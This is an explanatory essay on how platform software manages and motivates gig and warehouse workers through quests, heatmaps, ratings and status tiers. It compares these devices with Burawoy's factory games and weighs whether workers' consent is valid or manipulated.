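# Consent and Manipulation in the Algorithmic Management of Workers

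## How software manages and motivates workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do managers' tasks, such as assigning, pricing and evaluating work and disciplining workers. A ride-hail driver may go months without speaking to a supervisor. An app offers her a trip at a stated fare, records whether she accepts it and collects the passenger's rating. If her ratings fall too low, the company can close her account. Many of the app's other features are nominally optional, such as bonuses, maps of busy streets and messages suggesting that she keep driving. Scholars disagree about how much her agreement means when she responds to them. Labour sociologists have described such incentives as games that workers come to play willingly, and some philosophers call some of them manipulation. Others think the wrong lies in unequal power, regardless of what the app displays.

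The term "algorithmic management" dates from 2015, when Min Kyung Lee and three colleagues used it to describe how Uber and Lyft manage workers they do not formally employ. According to the review essay *Algorithmic Management*, the label had practical consequences because the platforms were then presenting themselves as neutral technology connecting two sets of entrepreneurs. In 2020, Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin sorted the software's functions into direction, evaluation and discipline. They classed both rewards and the replacement of workers as discipline.

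Stark and Vanden Broeck, in *Principles of Algorithmic Management*, argue that treating the software as an automated boss in a workplace is too narrow. They define algorithmic management as a joint activity of people and machines that reaches well beyond the firm, to customers among others. The narrower definition is enough for questions about what a company may do to its workers, but they have a point about customers, since passengers who rate their drivers do some of the supervising.

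### Where it is used

Platforms remain the clearest case of management by software. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (2026) describes companies in many countries that set pay, assign tasks and suspend workers by algorithm, often with no effective way to appeal. Software also manages platform workers who work remotely. *Algorithmic control* (2026), from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, draws on almost 4,000 responses from online platform workers in 15 countries, including software developers and teachers. Depending on the group, 64% to 70% of them faced leaderboards, and 71% to 76% faced points or ratings. These are forms of gamification, management's use of game elements such as points, levels, challenges and badges in real work. For almost a third of respondents, control came mainly through rankings and restricted access to tasks,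 with only moderate direct monitoring.

Estimates of how widely ordinary firms use algorithmic management vary considerably between surveys. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) reports that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of EU employees, allocates the tasks of 18% and determines the working hours of 10%. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), puts automatic scheduling much higher, at 24% of workers, and task allocation at 21%. In the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, based on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, 90% of managers in the United States said that their firms had at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan.

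The OECD attributes the high adoption rates to its broad definition, which counts a firm as an adopter if it has any one of 15 kinds of tool, including software that only records working time. Managers' answers also don't show how many workers each tool affects. Tools for evaluating workers, a group that covers targets, rewards, sanctions and leaderboards, were used by 35% of the European firms and 11% of the Japanese ones. Across all the countries, 23% of firms used software that rewards good performance, and 14% used software that punishes bad performance.

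Amazon's warehouses are an example from conventional employment. Bachmann (2025), in *The Game Behind the Gig Economy*, recounts a 2021 news report that the company was expanding a set of games with achievements and leaderboards for warehouse staff. Amazon said that playing was optional, but workers still had to meet the expected work rate, and the same report noted that the company would reprimand or fire those who fell short.

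In most workplaces that use algorithmic management, a human manager still acts on the software's recommendations. The review *Algorithmic Management* treats ride-hailing as a rare case in which the software acts without waiting for a manager. Research has concentrated on platforms and warehouses, so findings about drivers and couriers may not apply to an insurance office.

### Why platforms offer bonuses instead of giving orders

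A restaurant manager who expects a busy Friday puts more people on the rota. A platform usually cannot do this, or prefers not to, partly for legal reasons. The law professor Dubal (2023) points out in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* that American platforms class their drivers as independent contractors, and that the main legal sign of employment is control over how the work is done. A company that ordered drivers to work at a given place and hour would create evidence that they are employees, so it offers higher pay for working there at that time instead.

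Unpaid waiting gives platforms more reason to keep extra drivers on the road. Dubal cites an estimate, prepared for Uber and Lyft, that drivers spend roughly 40% of their time on the job waiting for a fare. Platforms in the United States generally pay nothing for this time outside New York City, which has a time-based wage floor. An extra driver therefore costs the platform very little and shortens the wait for passengers, but may leave other drivers waiting longer between fares.

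### The main devices

Uber has documented its incentives in unusual detail, so most of the specifics below are about Uber. Human Rights Watch's *Platform Economy Runs Inequality and Sidesteps Labor Rights* (2025) also found quests, challenges and surges at Lyft and DoorDash.

A quest is a bonus that a worker receives only by completing a set number of jobs within a set time. Uber's *Driver Promotions* gives the example of an extra $100 for 30 trips over three days. The driver has to choose a tier before the period begins, as Uber's *How Quest works* (2022) explains, and can then follow her progress in the app. Some newer quests set a target for earnings instead of jobs. *Quest Goals* (Giles 2024) describes a banner that reminds the driver of her qualifying earnings from the previous week while she chooses a tier. Quests get the firm more work on the days when it expects demand. In the 30-trip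 example, the driver gets none of the $100 until she completes the thirtieth trip, so her incentive to take another trip is strongest when she has already worked longest.

The consecutive-trip bonus works over minutes and hours instead of days. A driver sees a dollar amount on a zone of the map, starts a trip there, and collects the money if she completes two more trips without declining a ride, cancelling or going offline. Uber's *New promotion amounts by zone with Consecutive Trips* says the company offers this bonus where it expects more riders than available drivers. The bonus gives the driver a reason to accept the next two requests, whatever they are.

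Demand maps look more like plain information. Uber's *Piloting a new offline heatmap with delivery zones* (2026) describes a map for couriers that colors zones red, orange or yellow according to demand and updates every ten minutes. Uber's *Earnings Heatmap* describes another map, which shades the areas where the company forecasts higher earnings over the next hour, using four weeks of past data and current conditions. Workers learn where orders are likely to be, and the firm gets them to move there without sending them. There is decent evidence that the maps affect where workers go. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, a study that Uber published, compared drivers in ten cities who couldn't see the surge-price map during an outage with drivers who still could. Seeing the map made a statistically significant difference to where drivers went and how much they earned.

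Status levels reward a pattern of behaviour over a longer period. In the scheme that Uber (2026) introduced for couriers in California, anyone can be Green. Platinum requires 50 points, an acceptance rate of at least 50%, a cancellation rate of no more than 5%, and minimum scores for punctuality and customer satisfaction. Platinum couriers can go online anywhere at any time and get priority over lower levels for better-paid deliveries. Green and Gold couriers have to reserve a slot or find a zone that is still open. The scheme therefore makes the freedom to choose one's hours, which gig work is supposed to offer everybody, part of the reward. Couriers can still decline any single order, but the scheme leads them to decline fewer overall. The equivalent programme for drivers, which Uber (2026) relaunched in February, raises pay directly. Drivers at Gold level and above earn 5% more on most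 types of fare than those at the lowest level.

Platforms use ratings to threaten workers as well as reward them. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance* says that a driver may see a notice after a low score, a warning that she could lose access to the platform, and a report comparing her with her peers. This lets the firm control quality without inspectors, and the Chicago study that the article describes found that it worked, with service comparable to that of local taxis. But mistakes harm the drivers. In the survey by Human Rights Watch, 40 workers said that a platform had cut off their access, and nearly half of them were later cleared.

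Timed messages can encourage workers to stay on the job without offering them more pay. At 7:13 on New Year's morning in 2016, an Uber driver in Tampa, Florida, tried to log off, and the app showed a message saying he was $10 short of $330 in net earnings and asking whether he was sure. The New York Times reported the episode, and Truth on the Market's *How Uber Uses Innovative Management Tactics to Incentivize Its Drivers* (2017) quotes the message while defending the company. The quoted text offers him nothing extra for reaching that round figure, but Uber stood to gain another trip on a busy morning if he kept driving.

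Two drivers on the same street may also see different offers. Uber states that not all promotions are open to all drivers and that star ratings can affect eligibility. Dubal argues that bonuses also appear to reflect what the company has learned about each driver's habits and income targets. Because the calculation is hidden, she infers this partly from how firms set prices for consumers, so her claim is plausible but not established.

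### Two meanings of consent

Lindsey Cameron, a management professor who has studied ride-hail drivers, told Knowledge at Wharton that a driver may complete only a dozen rides in a shift but will interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. She sees each interaction as a chance for the system to produce consent, by which she means enthusiastic compliance with the rules. Some drivers follow every suggestion. Others turn the app off and on, or decline several rides in a row to try to push prices up. Both groups make small but real choices, and both stay online, as the company wants.

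Workplace consent means that workers willingly put effort into what management wants. The idea owes much to sociologist Michael Burawoy's 1970s study of factory games. The term describes both how people behave and how they feel about their work, and an observer can look for consent by riding along with them.

Valid consent is agreement that makes it morally permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who agrees. For example, surgery would be assault without the patient's consent. On most accounts, a serious lie or a threat can invalidate consent, even if the person agreed gladly.

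Workplace consent and valid consent can each exist without the other. Suppose an app falsely tells a driver that a nearby concert is about to end, and she happily spends two hours chasing the crowd. Her workplace consent is strong, but the app has manipulated her, and it is doubtful that she validly consented to those two hours, because she agreed on the basis of a false claim. Now suppose a clerk reads and understands his contract, has other job offers, and signs, but then does as little work as he can get away with. His consent to the job is valid, but he shows almost no workplace consent. Cameron reports that most app workers she talks to enjoy the work or think it better than their alternatives. This finding matters, but workers can be willing even when they are manipulated, so it cannot show by itself that the incentives treat them fairly.

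Software can get a worker to agree to something through rational persuasion, coercion or manipulation. Rational persuasion gives her reasons to weigh, such as an accurate map of demand or an honestly described bonus, since money is a reason to work. Coercion relies on threats that leave no acceptable alternative, as when a worker with no other income must take every order or lose her account. Manipulation is influence that fits neither category and that people usually consider wrong. Its exact definition is disputed, and much of the argument about algorithmic management depends on that dispute. The same quest could fit either of two published descriptions of platforms' incentives. Human Rights Watch writes that they look like rewards and work more like traps, while Truth on the Market sees them as an appeal to drivers' self-interest that lets supply meet demand.

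### A courier six deliveries short

In a hypothetical case, a courier has three hours left to make the six deliveries she needs to complete a quest that pays €60. Her base pay is about €10 an hour whether or not she finishes the quest, and she would rather go home than work for less than €20 an hour. The app shows only that she has six deliveries to go.

If she is certain to finish, three more hours bring €30 in base pay and €60 in bonus:

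(30 + 60) / 3 = €30 an hour

She should stay. But suppose that the platform has a forecast of its own, built from expected orders and the number of couriers nearby, and that it gives her a 40% chance. The bonus is then worth 0.4 × 60 = €24 on average:

(30 + 24) / 3 = €18 an hour

By her own standard she should go home. If her chance of success is p, staying pays on average 10 + 20p euros an hour, which reaches €20 when p is 50%. Her decision depends on whether her chance is above or below 50%, which she can't tell from the number of deliveries left. If she stays with a 40% chance, she will fail on six such evenings out of ten, earning €10 an hour for three hours' work.

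The sum leaves out her option to ride for an hour and stop if it goes badly, which makes starting a little more attractive than €18 suggests. She may also know things that the forecast misses, such as a restaurant that always has orders late in the evening.

It is unclear whether the courier is being manipulated. What the app shows is true, she chose the quest knowing that it was all or nothing, and employers do not normally volunteer the odds on a bonus. But the platform does not show her its forecast of a 40% chance of success, which would change her mind, and instead displays a figure that draws her attention to how close she is. Few people would hesitate to call it manipulation if the app had claimed a 90% chance, and few would complain if she had seen the 40% and stayed anyway. Her case lies between those two, and it may matter whether someone decided to leave the forecast out or a system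 merely settled on the message that kept couriers riding.

Domingo, an Uber driver in Los Angeles, had completed 95 of the 96 rides he needed for a $100 bonus, which he planned to spend on groceries. It was ten at night in a busy area, yet he drove around for 45 minutes wondering whether to give up, according to Dubal's *The House Always Wins*, published by the LPE Project. He eventually got the ride. He suspected that the app was passing him over for drivers who were further from their bonuses, to keep him on the road, though CBS News quotes him as saying he had no way to verify it. If he was right, the platform was also lowering his odds of earning the bonus, which is worse than not disclosing them.

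There is little evidence that Domingo was right. *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*, from the San Francisco Public Press, cites a survey by two campaign groups in which a third of drivers said that offers slowed down as they neared a bonus. That is a large share, but people tend to remember a slow period just before a bonus, and the groups had a position to argue for. Uber has denied part of the wider charge, saying in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database that a driver's quest status plays no part in setting fares. That statement does not address Domingo's complaint, which was about who gets the next trip.

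## How factory games won workers' consent

Factory workers on piece rates faced decisions like the courier's long before apps existed. A machine operator knew how many parts he had finished and how many more would earn him a bonus, and had to judge whether he could still reach the target. The best-known study of such workers is *Manufacturing Consent* (Burawoy 1982), first published in 1979. Its author, the Marxist sociologist Michael Burawoy, spent ten months as a machine operator in a Chicago factory. He wanted to know why workers worked as hard as they did and routinely consented to what he regarded as their own exploitation, whereas industrial sociologists since the 1930s had asked why workers did not work harder.

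Michael Burawoy was a 26-year-old graduate student when he took a job at the plant in 1974. It made diesel engine parts and belonged to the multinational Allis-Chalmers, according to Levien's *Un marxista sociológico* (2025), though Burawoy called it Allied. He told managers and fellow workers that he was there to do research. In Social Science Space's *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace* (2016), he recalled that they took little interest and worried more about his incompetence, which he thought could have killed somebody. When he asked people why they were working so hard, they became furious because they did not believe they were.

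Another sociologist, Donald Roy, had worked in the same plant thirty years earlier, when it was called Geer. In *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), Roy reported that operators held back output every day. They stopped once they reached an informal quota, and they "goldbricked", or loafed, on jobs that paid too little to be worth the effort. Burawoy found that operators still held back output, but he thought the company was getting a great deal of work out of them.

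### Making out

Operators called their game "making out", which meant producing enough pieces to earn bonus pay. Casas González (2024), in *The Production of Workers' Consent*, sets out the rules with the book's figures. For each job, the plant's methods department set a standard number of pieces per hour, which counted as 100%. An operator who fell short still received the base rate for the job, however little he produced. Above 100%, his base pay rose in proportion to his output. The contract gave 125% as the rate expected of a normal, experienced operator working for the bonus.

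An operator at 125% took home only about 15% more than one at 100%, because part of his pay did not vary with output. That part included a job-grade supplement, a cost-of-living allowance and an extra 25 cents an hour on the later shifts.

Operators treated 140% as the ceiling. If someone handed in more, the methods department might raise the standard, and everyone who later worked on that job would have to produce more for the same bonus. So an operator who did well on an easy job would report 140% and save the remaining pieces as a "kitty" for times when he could not make out. Higher management did not approve of this practice, known as banking, but shop-floor managers ignored it because they cared about how much work got done. Operators' own targets varied. Minotakis (2026), in *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy*, quotes Burawoy's remark that some were satisfied with 125%, while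 others were in a foul mood unless they reached 140%.

To make out, an operator needed fixtures from the tool crib attendant, materials from a truck driver and approval from an inspector. Casas González recounts that Burawoy's shift usually had one truck driver when it needed two, and two inspectors when it needed four. Operators who had to wait lost bonus pay and got angry at the auxiliary workers, although the company had hired too few of them. Sometimes operators drove an idle truck themselves or went into the crib for their own fixtures. This was against the rules, but when middle managers enforced them, there was chaos. Foremen generally helped operators make out by showing them the best tricks for a job and complaining to their own superiors when a standard was too tight.

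### Why players accept the rules

Burawoy did not think operators played mainly for money, because their base pay was safe and the bonus was fairly modest. The game made a boring shift pass faster and relieved some of the fatigue. Operators also judged one another and themselves by how well they played, so making out on a hard job won respect, while failing on an easy one was embarrassing.

Playing also led workers to accept the rules, which is the central claim of Burawoy's theory. In a line that Casas González quotes, he wrote that "one cannot play the game and at the same time question the rules". Taken literally, this is too strong, since operators complained constantly about particular standards. But someone who argues that the standard for one job is too tight has already accepted that the methods department sets standards and that pay depends on them. In Burawoy's account, workers'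 consent comes from the choices they make within the system every few minutes, rather than from approving of the system before they join in.

Operators ostracised "rate busters", who handed in more than 140% of the standard for a job. If management then raised that standard, operators could blame the rate buster. Burawoy thought that such increases, though a punishment, would strengthen the rules and workers' consent, as long as management limited them to jobs where output had gone well past the 140% ceiling.

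Workers stay engaged in the game only while the result is uncertain and partly in their control. An operator who is sure to hit the target has nothing to play for. If he will miss it whatever he does, he may as well take the guaranteed base pay and slow down. Burawoy called both situations a legitimation crisis. He also described a motivational crisis, in which workers stop caring whether they win.

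Companies can bring on such a crisis by changing the rules to protect their profits. Geer operated in a competitive market, and to save money it tightened its standards and spent less on retooling. Eventually the workers walked out. Allied had much more leeway, and when its engine division lost money in 1974, the corporation absorbed the loss or passed it on to customers instead of changing the standards. Whether workers had a game worth playing therefore depended on the firm's market position as well as the design of the bonus.

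### What the game did for the company

Marxists call the value that workers add beyond their wages "surplus value". Burawoy argued that a capitalist employer has to both secure this surplus and obscure it. Under feudalism, peasants could see what the lord took from them, because they handed it over as rent. A factory worker receives a wage for every hour, so he cannot see which part of his work covers his wage and which part produces the company's surplus. At Allied, the game directed his attention instead to how far his output was above 100%.

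The pay rules give a rough idea of what the company gained. If 25% more base pay raised total earnings by about 15%, base pay must have been about 60% of the total. Let an operator's hourly earnings at 100% output be 1. At 140% he earns

1 + (0.4 × 0.6) = 1.24

The worker has produced 40% more pieces for 24% more pay, so the company's wage cost per piece has fallen to about 89% of what it was (1.24 / 1.40). Both he and the company gain from his making out, which is what Burawoy meant by saying that the game coordinated their interests.

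Two other institutions supported the game. The first was what Burawoy called the internal labour market, through which the company filled vacancies with its own employees. Seniority brought better access to good jobs, more security and better benefits, which gave workers a reason to stay. An operator with an impossible standard or an unpleasant foreman could transfer instead of fighting. Transfers eased conflict with management and put workers in competition with each other. Casas González notes that foremen sometimes tried to block transfers because they would have to train a replacement.

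Burawoy called the other institution the internal state, meaning mainly the grievance procedure and collective bargaining. Together they gave workers enforceable rights and required management to respect the contract, but they also turned disputes into individual cases about the contract's terms. At the monthly union meetings, the president dismissed complaints that a worker had not filed individually or that the contract did not cover. When the company broke the contract and had to back down, the union and the procedure both gained credibility, without anyone having questioned management's right to run the plant. In that sense the procedure protected the company, though it also helped workers who could use it to reverse unfair decisions.

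### Despotic and hegemonic regimes

In his later work, Burawoy treated the Chicago plant as an example of a "hegemonic" regime, in which managers rely mainly on consent and keep force in the background for people who break the rules. The term comes from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who wrote that in America hegemony was born in the factory. Burawoy contrasted hegemonic regimes with the "despotic" regimes of early factories, which relied mainly on coercion. Supervision was close, discipline was harsh, and workers who lost their jobs might have nothing to live on. He attributed the shift to the growth of unions, labour law and welfare benefits. These made workers' incomes less dependent on their effort in a particular job, so employers had to persuade them to cooperate.

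Coercion still played a part. Burawoy accepted that people might come to work partly because they feared losing their jobs, but he argued that what they did at the machine owed more to consent produced on the shop floor.

In the 1980s, Burawoy worked in a Hungarian machine shop as part of his research. It had similar machinery and a piece-rate system, but no guaranteed minimum wage. Jobs were probably more secure than in Chicago, yet the workers worked harder because their wages were less secure, he told Social Science Space. If that is right, hard work alone is poor evidence of consent, because insecure wages can make people work even harder. The Chicago workers' effort was puzzling because their minimum wage was guaranteed.

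The regime that Burawoy described was already under threat when his book came out. McIntyre, in *Marxian labor process theory since Braverman*, points to international competition, which grew after the postwar boom ended in the 1970s and threatened both the welfare state and the internal rules of such factories. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed striking air-traffic controllers and replaced them with non-union employees. Minotakis quotes Burawoy admitting in 2012 that he had not anticipated this political offensive against labour. By then Burawoy had added another type of regime, "hegemonic despotism", in which workers make concessions because the company may close or move.

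### Whether the game explains consent

Burawoy never formally defined consent, but in the scattered remarks that Casas González has collected, he treats it as a willingness to cooperate that shows in what workers do and is distinct from what they think. The labour theorist Paul Thompson objected that consent implies some agreement with the way work is organised, whereas people may merely comply because the employer has power over them. The objection has some force. Operators who wanted more money from the job had to make out, so perhaps they were only complying. A man who hated every minute but needed the bonus for his rent could have produced the same 125% as one who enjoyed the challenge.

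*Permanent Pedagogy* (Sallaz, 2015) found a game at a call centre that produced effort without consent. The firm rushed new employees into taking calls before they were ready. They responded to the discomfort by trying to master the job, which became a game of learning. They worked intensely at first, but the game was hard to master and offered few rewards for carrying on, and many left. The firm got by with great effort from its workers and high turnover.

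Sallaz's finding counts against the idea that playing is enough to commit people to the rules. A defender of Burawoy could answer that the call centre lacked what kept workers at Allied, such as promotion by seniority and a bonus that experienced players could regularly win. That seems fair, but it means the game needed those institutions to produce lasting consent. If so, a company that copies only the targets and bonuses may get a few months of hard work from its workers before they quit.

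Casas González studied workers at a German electronics manufacturer she calls River High Tech, interviewed between 2017 and 2019, who kept working hard at targets they thought they could not meet. The firm competed for customers by promising early delivery, and it passed the pressure on to workers through their target times. Workers could ask for a new timing, but some said they had asked three or four times and nothing had happened. One assembler had to finish her devices by the same date that another department had to finish the circuit boards that went into them. She agreed that the date was unrealistic but still wanted to meet it, so she arranged with the other department to get the boards sooner.

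According to Burawoy's uncertainty condition, these workers should have given up. Casas González explains their persistence partly by conditions outside the factory, including earlier unemployment and the shortage of good jobs nearby. Many also took pride in the quality of their work. The assembler, who was 56 and remembered how hard it had been to find a job, said she hoped the managers saw her work and were happy with it, so that she could stay. The shop steward described how supervisors asked for volunteers to work on Saturdays. Employees were free to refuse, he said, but a temporary worker whose contract came up for renewal in two weeks would wonder whether refusing might count against them.

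These interviews are a serious problem for Burawoy's claim that fear of unemployment is not the immediate source of cooperation on the shop floor. They are less of a problem for the uncertainty condition. An operator at Allied who gave up on the bonus lost only the bonus, whereas workers at River High Tech believed that missed deadlines could lose the company customers and put them out of work. When they made up games, they chose ones they could win. Some raced each other at gluing circuit boards to make the work less monotonous. Others secretly improved their machines' programs and kept the time saved as a buffer, much as operators in Chicago had banked pieces. So the condition may still explain when workers lose interest in a game, although it cannot explain when they stop working hard. Workers' accounts of their own effort at one firm are not enough to settle the matter either way.

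Wolfgang Menz, a German sociologist whose work Casas González uses, thinks the game depends on players already sharing some idea of what counts as effort and what it ought to earn. The walkout at Geer fits this view, since workers whose beliefs all came from the game would have had little reason to find the new standards unfair. Menz also doubts the theory extends far beyond plants with small batches and piecework. Other critics object that Burawoy gave too little weight to gender, race and life outside work. Burawoy argued that race did not matter on the shop floor, even though about half the workers on his shift were Black and half were white, and they constantly told racial jokes.

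### Whether anyone was deceived

In Burawoy's account, the pay system obscured the surplus without depending on lies. Operators knew the standards and could have worked out for themselves that their pay rose more slowly than their output. Deceiving someone, by contrast, normally means leading him to believe something false, usually on purpose. Burawoy also rejected the idea that a dominant class simply feeds its ideology to workers through schools or churches. For him, ideology is the way people experience their relations with others, and it grows out of what they do all day, so workers can fail to see the surplus even if no one has hidden it.

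Burawoy was not entirely consistent about whether management planned the game's effects. In his interview with Social Science Space, he said it was "very, very clever on the part of management" that workers did not think they were working hard. But his own evidence makes a deliberate plan look doubtful. Shop-floor managers tolerated banking, which their superiors did not approve of, and the game had grown partly out of workers' struggles with management over the rules. The critic David Knights complained that Burawoy treated all managers as sharing an interest in obscuring the surplus, despite the competing factions among them.

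Someone who rejects Marx's theory of value may also deny that there was anything to hide. On that view, workers received the wage they had agreed to, and the company earned a return on its machines and the risk it took. Even so, the bonus plausibly made operators think more about how close they were to 140% and less about how the company divided its income.

The courier's app also drew attention to a target, but it left out a forecast that would have led her to go home. An operator who fully understood surplus value would still have earned the same bonus for the same pieces that night, and might still have preferred playing the game to being bored. His knowledge might have changed how he voted or what he wanted his union to demand.

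### Consent and legitimacy

Burawoy's work suggests some tests for telling consent from coercion. Workers must have real choices, however narrow, and base pay that does not depend on winning. Their effort must affect the result. Management must stick to the rules and punish only those who break them. If a bonus scheme fails these tests, much of the workers' effort probably comes from fear or need.

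They are tests of whether workers will cooperate, but a scheme could pass all of them and still be unfair. Sociologists who follow Max Weber study legitimacy, but by this they mean people's belief that an arrangement is rightful, which can be mistaken. Burawoy's moral objection to the factory came from his Marxism. He held that employers exploit workers by appropriating what they produce, and that consent helped this to continue. He therefore could never accept workers' willingness as a defence of the company. A reader who does not share his view of exploitation needs another way to judge the bargain.

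## How drivers and couriers play the platforms' games

Ride-hail drivers have almost none of the things that kept Burawoy's machine operators in the game. They generally earn nothing while they wait for a fare, and years of service don't lead to an easier job. They have no foreman to pass on tricks and usually no workmates to brag to. Yet many of them give the company a good deal more than it pays for, which would be surprising if lasting consent needed the institutions that Burawoy described.

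### Small choices, many times a shift

Lindsey Cameron attributes drivers' consent to the hundred or more interactions they have with the app in a shift. Ride-hailing consists of very small tasks, most of which give the driver a choice. Drivers can accept or decline a ride, follow the app's directions or another map's, and talk to the passenger or keep quiet. Cameron told Knowledge at Wharton that this feeling of choice is one reason people like the work so much.

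Cameron's *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024) draws on a seven-year study of ride-hailing. She calls it an engagement tactic when drivers follow the app's suggestions and a deviance tactic when they game them. One driver in a college town, for example, sat outside the dormitories on the day before Thanksgiving and declined requests until an airport trip that usually paid $40 paid $160. Cameron argues that both kinds of tactic elicit consent, which she defines as "active, enthusiastic participation by workers to align their efforts with managerial interests". Both also let drivers see themselves as skilful.

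Cameron uses "good bad job" to describe work that people find attractive and meaningful although its structure is poor. Drivers may earn less than the minimum wage, have weaker insurance cover between rides, and struggle to reach anyone when something goes wrong. Cameron told Knowledge at Wharton that she drove part-time for three years without speaking to a single Uber employee. Once she sat logged on in the rain in Washington for three hours without getting a ride, while other cars picked up passengers around her. Support insisted that she was eligible for rides, and the company apologised the next day for a fault in the system.

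She thinks the feeling of choice can mask such problems. That may be true of some drivers, but many had compared driving with other jobs they could get, at Walmart or a petrol station, and judged it better. They could be right about that and still see clearly what is wrong with it.

### Two games in the same job

Different drivers play for different prizes, Cameron found in *“Making Out” While Driving*. Over four years she conducted 136 interviews with 63 drivers in 23 North American cities, speaking to most of them again at least eighteen months after their first interview. She also drove for 160 hours and kept notes on 112 rides as a passenger. All but one of the drivers needed the money for essentials such as utility bills. Most knew no other drivers, and one man said he saw them as icons in the passenger app.

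Some drivers played what she calls the relational game, in which they tried to give passengers a good ride and treated the customer rating as their score. One man carried three phone chargers, water, an umbrella, two blankets and gum. He once gave two hungry football fans some sausage and joked that they would talk about him for the rest of their lives. Another spent two months trying, for fun, to raise his rating from 4.8 to 4.9, though the company required only a rating in the mid-4s. These drivers also tended to trust the app's suggestions. One credited good days to "God and the algorithm", and another accepted 98% to 99% of rides.

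Drivers who play the efficiency game try to earn as much as possible for the time they spend driving. They put a bag on the front seat to discourage passengers from sitting there and refuse to stop at McDonald's. They distrust alerts about high fares, and a few drive away from the areas the alerts recommend. Because the app doesn't account for petrol, waiting time and wear on the car, many keep their own accounts in spreadsheets or notebooks. One driver believed that when he was a few rides short of a bonus, the company sent him on hour-long trips so that he would run out of time. His complaint resembles Domingo's and is just as hard to verify.

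Cameron emphasizes whether drivers can tell that they have won. Drivers playing the relational game know they have won when they get a five-star rating, but drivers playing the efficiency game never know whether a better ride was available. She associates certainty with a friendly view of the company and doubt with a hostile one. Her interviews do not show whether the game or the attitude came first. Drivers who already distrusted the company might well choose the efficiency game, which requires record-keeping.

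The efficiency game is closer to "making out", the game Burawoy saw machine operators play in Chicago, since players trade effort against pay. But the machine operators knew the rate for a job before they started it. The relational game suits the company better than any game Burawoy saw, because drivers provide clean cars, conversation and free water at their own expense, and the company rewards them with star ratings.

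### Grinding

In *Gamification and work games*, Vasudevan and Chan (2022) studied what Uber drivers write to one another. They read 157 threads on UberPeople.net, a large forum for drivers, and examined 44 screenshots of the app and 16 tutorial videos that drivers had made. To protect the people who wrote the posts, they reworded the ones they quote, so the quotations give the drivers' meaning but not their exact words.

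"Grinding" is a term borrowed from video games, where it means doing repetitive tasks for a long time to earn a reward. An Uber driver grinds when she accepts the terms of the quests and status levels and works through them. One driver wrote that a quest had taken nearly the whole week and left no time for anything else. Others complained that after they completed a challenge, the next offer required more work for less money. A committed grinder replied that drivers could still make a living if they took more passengers and spent longer on the road, and that nobody had said the job was easy.

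Some drivers found the experience disturbing. One described losing track of time until the work was over, which Vasudevan and Chan compare to the "zone" that slot-machine gamblers enter. Another said the job felt like an addiction, nice at first and then really bad, because you find yourself accepting quests that aren't worth the work. The addiction comparison does not show that the driver was clinically addicted, and the researchers did not try to measure how many drivers feel this way. But besides long hours, the driver complained that the incentives led to bad choices, a complaint Burawoy's operators did not make about making out.

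*Chasing the Pink* (Mason, 2019) gives the fullest account of how a rating can motivate a driver. Sarah Mason, who drove for Lyft in Los Angeles from 2016, felt sick when her weekly summary showed that her score had dropped from 4.91 to 4.79 with no explanation. The score was an average of her last hundred reviews, so she drove as much as she could to replace the bad ones. She stocked the car with water, breakfast bars and sweets, vacuumed obsessively and washed the car every other day. Eventually her score rose to 4.93. She was losing money on the sweets, and a rating had no effect on a driver's pay or bonuses as long as it stayed above 4.6.

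Lyft also sent her a challenge every Sunday, such as a $63 bonus for 34 rides in a week, about $1.85 a ride. Her weekly bonuses had once been $100 to $220. She noticed that targets rose when she kept hitting them and that a generous offer sometimes arrived after she had stayed away. Under an earlier bonus scheme, she sometimes drove more than 50 hours a week, partly because she needed the money and partly from what she calls a "bizarre desire to beat the game".

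Mason had read Burawoy and tells her story in his terms, so it is less independent evidence for his theory. Still, her behaviour over the rating is hard to explain by money. She writes that the system works on her "even though I know better", so understanding such a game may not be enough to free a player from it.

Pay explains more of the couriers' behavior in Budapest. Ürmössy (2024), in *Consent and Resistance*, interviewed seven bicycle couriers who worked for the delivery company Foodpanda, and worked as one herself for 25 hours. On certain days, usually in bad weather or over holidays, the company ran a "Panda challenge". A courier who made ten deliveries in a day received an extra 2,400 forints, about €6, and one who made fifty received 50,000, about €130. Five times as many deliveries brought more than twenty times the bonus. The couriers she interviewed typically set a daily target,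 and many aimed for fifty deliveries.

Ürmössy calls the challenge highly addictive and says it leads to heavy self-exploitation. Fifty deliveries took a punishing 12 to 16 hours by bicycle. But by her figures, it also paid well. One courier, whom she calls Otto, earned about 350,000 forints a month for 35 hours a week, or roughly 2,300 an hour. The bonus alone added between 3,100 and 4,200 forints for each hour of the long day, on top of the usual pay, which gave Otto a good reason to put up with getting soaked.

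Another courier, Archibald, gave a different reason for working a fourteen-hour day. A friend had done 49 deliveries, and Archibald had told him he would do 52. A third, Gregory, worked 85 to 100 hours a week. The company's ranking sorts couriers into ten groups and lets the higher ones choose their shifts earlier, and Gregory had been preoccupied with it at first. He said this was practically how he had ruined a relationship, but he also thought the ranking was fair and said he needed its strictness to manage his life. Several of his colleagues called riders in the top groups maniacs, and sometimes legends.

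### Playing against the app

Drivers also invent games the company did not intend, which Vasudevan and Chan call "oppositional play". Their best example began with a change to surge pricing, the extra pay for trips in busy areas. Surge had multiplied the driver's fare, but in 2018 Uber began testing a fixed dollar amount instead.

When surge multiplied fares, a doubling added $40 to a $40 trip and $8 to an $8 trip. A flat surge of $8 adds the same amount to either, so a driver now does best to use it on a short trip and be free again quickly. Uber offered surge to attract drivers to busy areas, but drivers on the forum worked out that they could enter a surge zone, secure the extra amount, and then leave and apply it to an ordinary trip in a neighbouring town. They called this "Mario Karting", after the racing video game in which players collect power-ups, and said it left them a larger share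 of what the passenger paid than a trip inside the zone would have.

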